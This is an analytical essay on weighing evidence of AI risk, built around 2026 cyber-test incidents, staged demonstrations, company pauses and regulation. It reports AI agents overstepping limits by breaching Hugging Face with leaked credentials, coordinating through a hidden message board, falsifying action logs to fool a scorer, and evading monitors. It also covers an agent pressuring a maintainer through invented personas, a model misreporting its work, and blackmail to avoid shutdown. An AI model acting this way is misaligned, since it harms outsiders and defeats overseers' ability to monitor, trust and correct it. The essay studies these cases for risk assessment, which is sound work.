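In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit software security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and ran each agent in an isolated environment. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of what followed to an internal research model, never intended for release, that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

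OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. They took no payment from OpenAI, and their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were working on a benchmark whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software library. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, got into Hugging Face's production systems, and copied private data and code.

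The participation rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 3.5% took part. The first rate is evidence about what an agent does once it finds a group already misbehaving, and the second about how often an agent in such a test ends up attacking an outsider. Neither rate applies to a single agent working for a customer.

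The agents had little to gain from the attack. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

### What the agents were after

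Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participating agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The Center for AI Safety had reported earlier in August that the agents' aim was to steal the answers to the test.

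The difference matters because an agent that steals answers is cheating on one task, while an agent that studies how to deceive its scorer is learning to defeat a form of oversight. But the evidence for the 60% is fairly weak. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for their analysis, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

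There is better evidence that agents recognised they were exceeding their task. Their instructions allowed only one route to a solution, and in the transcripts they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope or questioned whether it was ethical. For many agents, this contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it amounted to social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

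In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified the log of their own actions in small, experimental ways. In their reasoning, the agents described this as a way to fool the automated scorer and rarely mentioned hiding from people. That offers an assessor only limited reassurance, because people investigating an incident rely on the same logs.

A statement that an incident involved no malicious intent can refer to the company or to its AI agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would clear OpenAI of planning the attack, but it leaves open what the agents would do in pursuit of another goal. In the loss-of-control threat model, a system can do great harm without hostility if it treats other people's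 property and safety as obstacles to finishing its task.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but the investigators did not check this claim.

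The UN panel had offered two interpretations of the breach, neglected cybersecurity and a dangerous tendency that comes from training, and the reports partly support both. OpenAI's measures to isolate its agents failed, and the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. The reports give less support to the idea that the agents had adopted their own goals, since nearly everything they did was meant to help them or other agents pass a test. Even the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others may have been applying their training in collaboration, or treating other agents' requests as instructions.

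### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The intrusions into three organisations, which Anthropic found in its own records, also happened during cyber tests. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported that the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that malicious software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach real systems.

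OpenAI's agents had to get past controls meant to isolate them, whereas Anthropic's staff had created the opportunity by mistake. If a model is told to attack a simulated network and mistakes a real network for part of the exercise, the incident provides little evidence about whether the model would knowingly attack a stranger. It is still evidence of the model's capability and of weak safeguards at the company.

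A likelihood ratio can express the difference, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose an assessor is judging whether a model tends to attack outsiders knowingly. In a misconfigured test, she thinks a model with that tendency would attack the real system 90% of the time, and a model without it would do so by mistake 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If the model instead had to break through a barrier and wrote that the target was out of scope, she might put the figures at 90% and 10%, a ratio of 9. A prior of 20% would rise to 27% in the first case and 69% in the second. She should therefore check whether the model's reasoning shows any sign that it recognised the system as real.

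Both companies' incidents are also relevant to deliberate misuse. An attacker with a similar model that lacked safeguards could direct the same skills at a chosen target, so the models' reasons for acting matter less for this risk.

### AISI's 122 runs

Unlike most incident reports, AISI's *Incident Report* includes the number of times nothing went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent had escaped.

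| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

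Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 4.5% to 14.4% overall and about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 alone, so the overall rate doesn't describe that model or the others very well.

Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and it also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another company's agent had left in public. One agent's behaviour therefore made similar behaviour in later runs more likely. If AISI's runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones (an illustrative number), the interval for all models would be about 3% to 21%.

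The 8.2% rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Ordinary users don't usually ask an agent to break into a network, and the products they use have filters that AISI had switched off. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. If the rate carried over to ordinary use, an agent would take unsanctioned action against outsiders in about 82,000 of every million sessions. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

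The result is more informative about other cyber tests, since AISI described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the day AISI published, and that some of the attempts the two organisations described had succeeded. Such tests matter for loss of control because they often use the least restricted models.

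AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were affecting real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. The maintainer would have received the same malicious code in either case, but an agent that thought he was fictional would be easier to correct than one that knew he was real.

### Staged demonstrations

Researchers can study misbehaviour without waiting for an incident. They can write a scenario in which misbehaving would help a model reach its goal, and see what the model does. In 2025, Anthropic gave models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

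This experiment became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI systems might "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the evidence was much weaker than its reputation suggested, and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

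Research on teaching apes sign language had seemed promising. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But she might have been naming the water and then the bird, and nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

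Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

- **Reliance on anecdotes.** A famous story about GPT-4 has it hiring a worker online and deceiving him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser.
- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This is what we would expect if models simply follow instructions.
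- **Weak theory.** If researchers give a model two conflicting goals, it will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. The result seems alarming when one of the goals is to avoid shutdown, but a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts.
- **Exaggerated interpretation.** An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a wish to commit crimes, and a model can play many roles.

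The blackmail scenario's designers acknowledged that it put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues therefore considered it poor evidence of how often models would blackmail people in less contrived situations.

Defenders of staged demonstrations can reply that one example is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do something. In an earlier experiment, a model traded on inside information and then lied about it. "Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure" calls this result an "existence proof" and does not estimate how often it would happen. Defenders can also point out that current models do nothing until someone gives them a task, so any experiment has to supply a situation, and that it is better to find a dangerous tendency in a fictional company than in a real one.

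*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. We might expect the opposite if the model had been playing a villain because the scenario called for one. However, Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random. The model may have been more likely to mention a test when it was already reasoning towards refusal, so the comparison doesn't establish that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

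Part of the critique does not apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI had planted a secret or scripted a villain's role, and the targets were real. AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, as Terrace would have wanted. It described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and said that this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently. AISI's judgement is more persuasive because its own researchers had been so critical of earlier evidence a year before.

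Other parts of the critique still apply. Impossible tasks put agents under pressure much as the blackmail scenario did, although OpenAI and AISI had not intended this. Neither organisation ran a matching set of solvable tasks for comparison. When investigators describe agents as altruistic or excited, they are relying on written reasoning that may not reflect what caused the behaviour. The incidents are strong evidence that some models will deceive people and break into systems to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that any model has a lasting hidden goal, which is what people usually fear when they talk about scheming.

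### What incident databases count

Incident databases seem to offer a way to measure whether AI is becoming more harmful. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded about 2,700 AI incidents in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be at least 6,900, 50% more than in 2025.

These records come from media reports, so they reflect press attention as well as harm, and they miss anything a company keeps private. The OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in May 2026 could not have appeared in a news-based database until OpenAI described them in August.

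A count of incidents also doesn't account for how much people use AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 70% rise in incidents would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 15%. The 15% fall is the relevant figure for judging whether the systems are becoming safer, and the 70% rise for judging the total burden on society.

Incident counts also depend on the unit chosen. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, 700 agents or 41 compromised servers, and AISI's study as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. A database that counts events gives an attack by hundreds of agents the same weight as a single faked video. Most of the increase in recorded incidents could therefore come from small frauds that have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

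A smaller collection with consistent criteria can be more useful. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results. These cases can't provide a rate either, but an assessor can read them all and look for recurring causes. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues had permission for neither at OpenAI. Such access would help show whether a behaviour came from a badly designed test or from training, which counting news stories can't do.

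### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Industries such as aviation study near misses because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Near misses show which safeguards failed, and whether the last one worked as intended or only happened to prevent the harm.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

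- In May, agents in training began to leave one another notes. By about 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software library.
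- On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the flaws they had used.
- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed. The next day agents built a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had repaired the flaws but kept running a persistent model on impossible tasks, and the model found other flaws. The managers responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. This shows that a company may treat a near miss as an ordinary security fault and overlook what it reveals about the model. An assessor should raise her estimate that safeguards will fail in a similar way again, unless the company has since changed how it responds. OpenAI has shut down the model and announced closer monitoring, which should help.

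The attack also ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, by which time agents had gained control of parts of its infrastructure, partly by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Treating the whole episode as a success for human oversight would be too generous.

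In AISI's case, the last safeguard was people's caution. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. If a careful reviewer caught 95% of such attempts, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts got through. A safeguard that has stopped one attempt may therefore still fail soon.

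But an incident that nearly caused one kind of harm may have been very far from causing another. If the reviewer had accepted the code, attackers might have got into the computers of everyone who used that software. Many more things would have had to go wrong before anyone died, let alone 10% of humanity. An assessor should record what the next step would have been, and avoid calling every serious incident a narrow escape from catastrophe.

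### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

AI has not caused a global catastrophe, although hundreds of millions of people use it. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record without failures. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest probability still reasonably compatible with seeing no events.

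The five other models in AISI's study, for example, took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/44, or about 7%. This result is therefore compatible with a rate close to the overall 8.2%.

The level of catastrophic risk that a record without catastrophes can rule out depends on what counts as a trial. If each year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). Hardly anyone has proposed a risk that high. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

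If each run of an AI system is a trial, a billion runs without a catastrophe would put the limit at only three in a billion per run. But companies might carry out ten billion runs the following year, and at that limit we would expect 30 catastrophes. The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A billion conversations with chatbots that had no access to anything important provide little evidence about what a much more capable agent might do with control of a data centre.

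Some philosophers argue that a record of survival is even weaker evidence of safety when the danger is human extinction. Nobody would be left to observe an extinction, so every observer finds that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Survival may therefore be no evidence that the risk was low. Nick Bostrom and others have called this effect an "anthropic shadow".

In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably conclude that they probably meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival would be some evidence that the risk has been low. Philosophers disagree about whether the cases are alike, because the prisoner existed before the shots and knew he might die.

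The objection is weak for catastrophes short of extinction. If AI had killed 10% of humanity, the survivors would know about it. People could also observe smaller disasters and near misses, so an assessor can use these to estimate risk without settling the philosophical question.

For AI, the dispute makes only a modest difference so far because the record is short. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has carried a 10% annual risk of extinction since late 2022, and otherwise considers the risk negligible. At that annual risk, humanity would have a 66% chance of surviving four years. If she treats survival as ordinary evidence, her 10% falls to about 6.8%. If she accepts the objection, it stays at 10%.

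## Interpreting company decisions and government action

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Readers could take this as confirmation of the danger or as a sign that the company would keep it under control. Both readings are reasonable, because decisions by companies and governments are evidence of both what insiders believe about a danger and how strongly people will respond to it. Insiders' beliefs matter because insiders have seen tests and incidents that outsiders haven't. The strength of the response affects how likely safeguards are to fail.

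### How one pause can push an estimate both ways

In an example with invented figures, an assessor gives a 20% chance that OpenAI's newest agents are strongly inclined to break out of their test environments and a 25% chance that safeguards would fail to contain such agents, so she puts the chance of an uncontained breakout at 5%. She expects OpenAI to pause training 60% of the time if its agents have this tendency and 20% of the time if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a pause would raise her estimate that the agents have this tendency from 20% to 43%.

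But she has also learned that the company will stop work when it finds a problem, so she may lower her 25%. Her new total depends on how far she lowers it:

| Chance that safeguards fail, after the pause | Chance of an uncontained breakout |
|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | 10.7% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% |

She has to more than halve her estimate that safeguards will fail before the pause becomes good news overall.

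News that OpenAI has paused over a dangerous tendency in its models could lower an estimate of the risk from OpenAI but raise an estimate of the risk from all developers together. Rival companies train similar models by similar methods, so their models probably have the tendency too. OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence that its rivals would also pause.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in 2026. Right after the attack on Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access,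 and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI denied that the Hugging Face breach was the only reason for the August measures and said it was raising its standards generally as models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders would learn more from a pause prompted by private test results than from one prompted only by a breach they already knew about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives both reasons, the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI had already published that early evidence, so the pause gave outsiders less new information than it seemed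 to.

OpenAI used the September pause to make repairs. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and cut off internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

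METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

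The pause was also short. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 89 days, an 11-day halt delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so an assessor who checked the news in mid-October could have wrongly recorded the pause as still in place.

### The shelved release

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

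OpenAI's decision to shelve the agent is good evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, since the company gave up a planned product. The decision is weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI feared a catastrophe. Customers don't want an agent with these faults, so a company that never thought about catastrophic risk might have shelved it too.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation. The new model refuses more high-risk cyber requests by default, and OpenAI concedes that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These limits are a real commercial sacrifice. OpenAI also set the price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's and released the model two days before its rival Anthropic began trading on the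 stock market.

The successor had not clearly overcome the shelved model's faults. OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. On most alignment tests it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

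These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could still be much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider would need the results of both 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI kept or relaxed the standard it applied in September.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that people would be unlikely to take unless they held the belief it expresses. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if the degree taught nothing useful. The action must require a sacrifice that people without the belief would be unwilling to make, because otherwise observers can't use it to tell who holds the belief.

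We can write this down for a company that considers only its own interests. It will pause if:

p × L + R > C

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that continuing would cause an accident that a pause would prevent, L what the accident would cost the company, R the goodwill it earns by pausing, and C the cost of the pause. A pause implies that p is greater than (C − R) / L. If a pause costs $200 million, earns no goodwill and prevents an accident that would cost $10 billion, the company must put p above 2%. The lower limit falls to 0.5% if the pause earns $150 million of goodwill, and there is no lower limit if the company only makes a statement that costs it nothing.

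Because L is the company's own loss rather than the world's, OpenAI's pauses are mostly evidence that it expected more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which would hurt its business. They reveal much less about its estimate of human extinction. The company said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If so, the pauses are stronger evidence, but this is the company's own account of what it gave up.

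Companies usually give up little by making conditional offers. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Anthropic would give up nothing unless both conditions were met. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

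The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about AI, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. The State of AI quotes his statement that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt" and mentions that Anthropic's safeguards research lead had resigned in February. Giving up shares in a company that investors would soon value at $1.5 trillion is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said. But a large company will nearly always employ a few people with extreme views, so one sincere resignation is weak evidence of what most insiders think.

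### The employees' letter

A statement with many signatories helps with that problem. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later put the total at about 1,337.

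Signing probably carried little risk for most of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was near the top of the list, so his staff had little reason to fear punishment for joining him. The signatories also asked for government help in slowing the whole field, which would not put their own employers at a disadvantage. Still, 267 people (24%) signed anonymously, which suggests that some thought being named could harm them.

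The letter is better evidence than a company statement because hundreds of people with inside knowledge chose separately to sign. But the list doesn't include the number of employees who declined, and the significance of 330 signatures depends on whether a company has 1,000 employees or 10,000. Many people also join Anthropic because they already worry about AI, so its 533 signatures may reflect whom it hires more than what they have seen there. An assessor should give more weight to each signature from a company that doesn't recruit on that basis.

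### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this promise might have forced the company to stop while competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

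The change clearly weakens the expected response. It may also be evidence about the danger, because a company loses nothing by keeping a pledge it never expects to act on. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and risked damaging it by backing down, so it may have thought there was a real chance of reaching the limits before its protections were ready. If so, the weaker response and the evidence of danger both raise the risk estimate. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the 20% to 27%. If the assessor also raised the chance of failed safeguards from 25% to 35%, her total would go from 5% to 9.5%.

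Anthropic may have had less alarming reasons. It may have decided that its original limits were too low, or that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. California's SB 53 may also have mattered. The law, in force since January 2026, allows fines for developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which made an absolute promise legally riskier to leave in place. Because of these alternatives, the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.5 than to 5. The conclusion about the response doesn't change, because outsiders have lost a promise they could have held Anthropic to, whatever its reasons were.

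The company still restrains itself in some cases. It limited the release of Mythos because of the model's cyber abilities, and told investors that this might have reduced its revenue. In September, however, it said that its new models would trigger 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That would be an improvement if the removed interventions were false alarms, but we would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through to tell.

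### The share offering

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. The Harvard Gazette quoted the prospectus as warning of an "existential threat to humanity", but other accounts quote a more qualified sentence. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (People Matters) quotes the warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranked the risk factors among the most extreme in the history of share offerings.

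US law requires companies to tell prospective investors about risks. Suppose managers who took catastrophic risk seriously would include a warning about it 95% of the time, and managers who thought it remote would include one 80% of the time to be safe. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise a 25% estimate that Anthropic's managers take the risk seriously to only 28%. The length of Anthropic's risk section adds little evidence. It took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, but cautious lawyers would produce the same difference.

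The specific factual claims are more useful because a company can be liable for false ones. Anthropic disclosed that in tests its models had tried to resist being shut down, concealed or manipulated information, and engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail", according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The company also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A company has a commercial reason to exaggerate that advantage, but exaggerating in a prospectus is riskier than in a blog post.

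Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price ended the first day 17% higher, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Demand for the shares despite the warning does not show that investors think the danger is small. An investor who expected human extinction would gain nothing by avoiding the shares, even if she turned out to be right, so her opinion need not affect the price.

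### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company calls dangerous, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's 24 November newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatories.

The evidence for the three main charges differs. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, which matches the "virtuous cycle" in the prospectus. The second is that it weakened its safety pledges, which the February policy confirms. The third is that it lobbied for rules that suit itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the more specific allegation that it tried to weaken bills in California and New York. This is the organisers'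 account, and an assessor would need the company's letters to legislators or its proposed amendments to judge it.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the statement's unusual mix of signatories, which includes safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement makes it less likely that the complaint comes from one faction. But the signatories disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so they can't all have signed because they think the risk is high. The statement is therefore evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but hardly any evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

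Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the funding for AI safety work, and that this discourages researchers from criticising the company. If that is even partly true, safety researchers who signed took a professional risk that a co-founder of the rival xAI, who also signed, did not.

*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond. In September, after a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This comparison with competitors does not answer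 the signatories' complaint that the whole race is unsafe, because even the best safeguards in the industry could be inadequate.

### Scoring what companies promise

Researchers have tried to measure commitments more systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It records a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasoning.

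Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the columns suggests that companies could make better commitments, because some competitor had already made each of them. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

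Some companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards, since each company could cite the others as justification. Anthropic added a condition based on competitors the following February. Its score of 34% therefore applies to an earlier policy, and assessors shouldn't quote it as a judgement on the current one.

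The study scores companies' written frameworks, but a company may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests. Checking conduct requires access, such as METR had when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. There have been too few of these reviews, covering too few companies, to estimate how often developers keep their commitments.

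### Government action from announcement to enforcement

News reports often describe a government measure as if it were already being enforced when officials have only announced it. After the announcement, a legislature or agency still has to enact the measure, its duties have to come into force, and someone has to enforce it against a company that would otherwise have behaved differently.

| Measure | Stage reached | Status |
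|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Announced | Companies signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI | In force | The Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| US directive on two Anthropic models | Enforced | Issued 12 June 2026; models offline for nearly three weeks |

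The accord that six companies signed with President Trump commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reports that Trump has since appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but an official overseeing a voluntary accord still can't punish companies for breaking it. The accord would be better evidence if an auditor published a finding unfavorable to one of the signatories.

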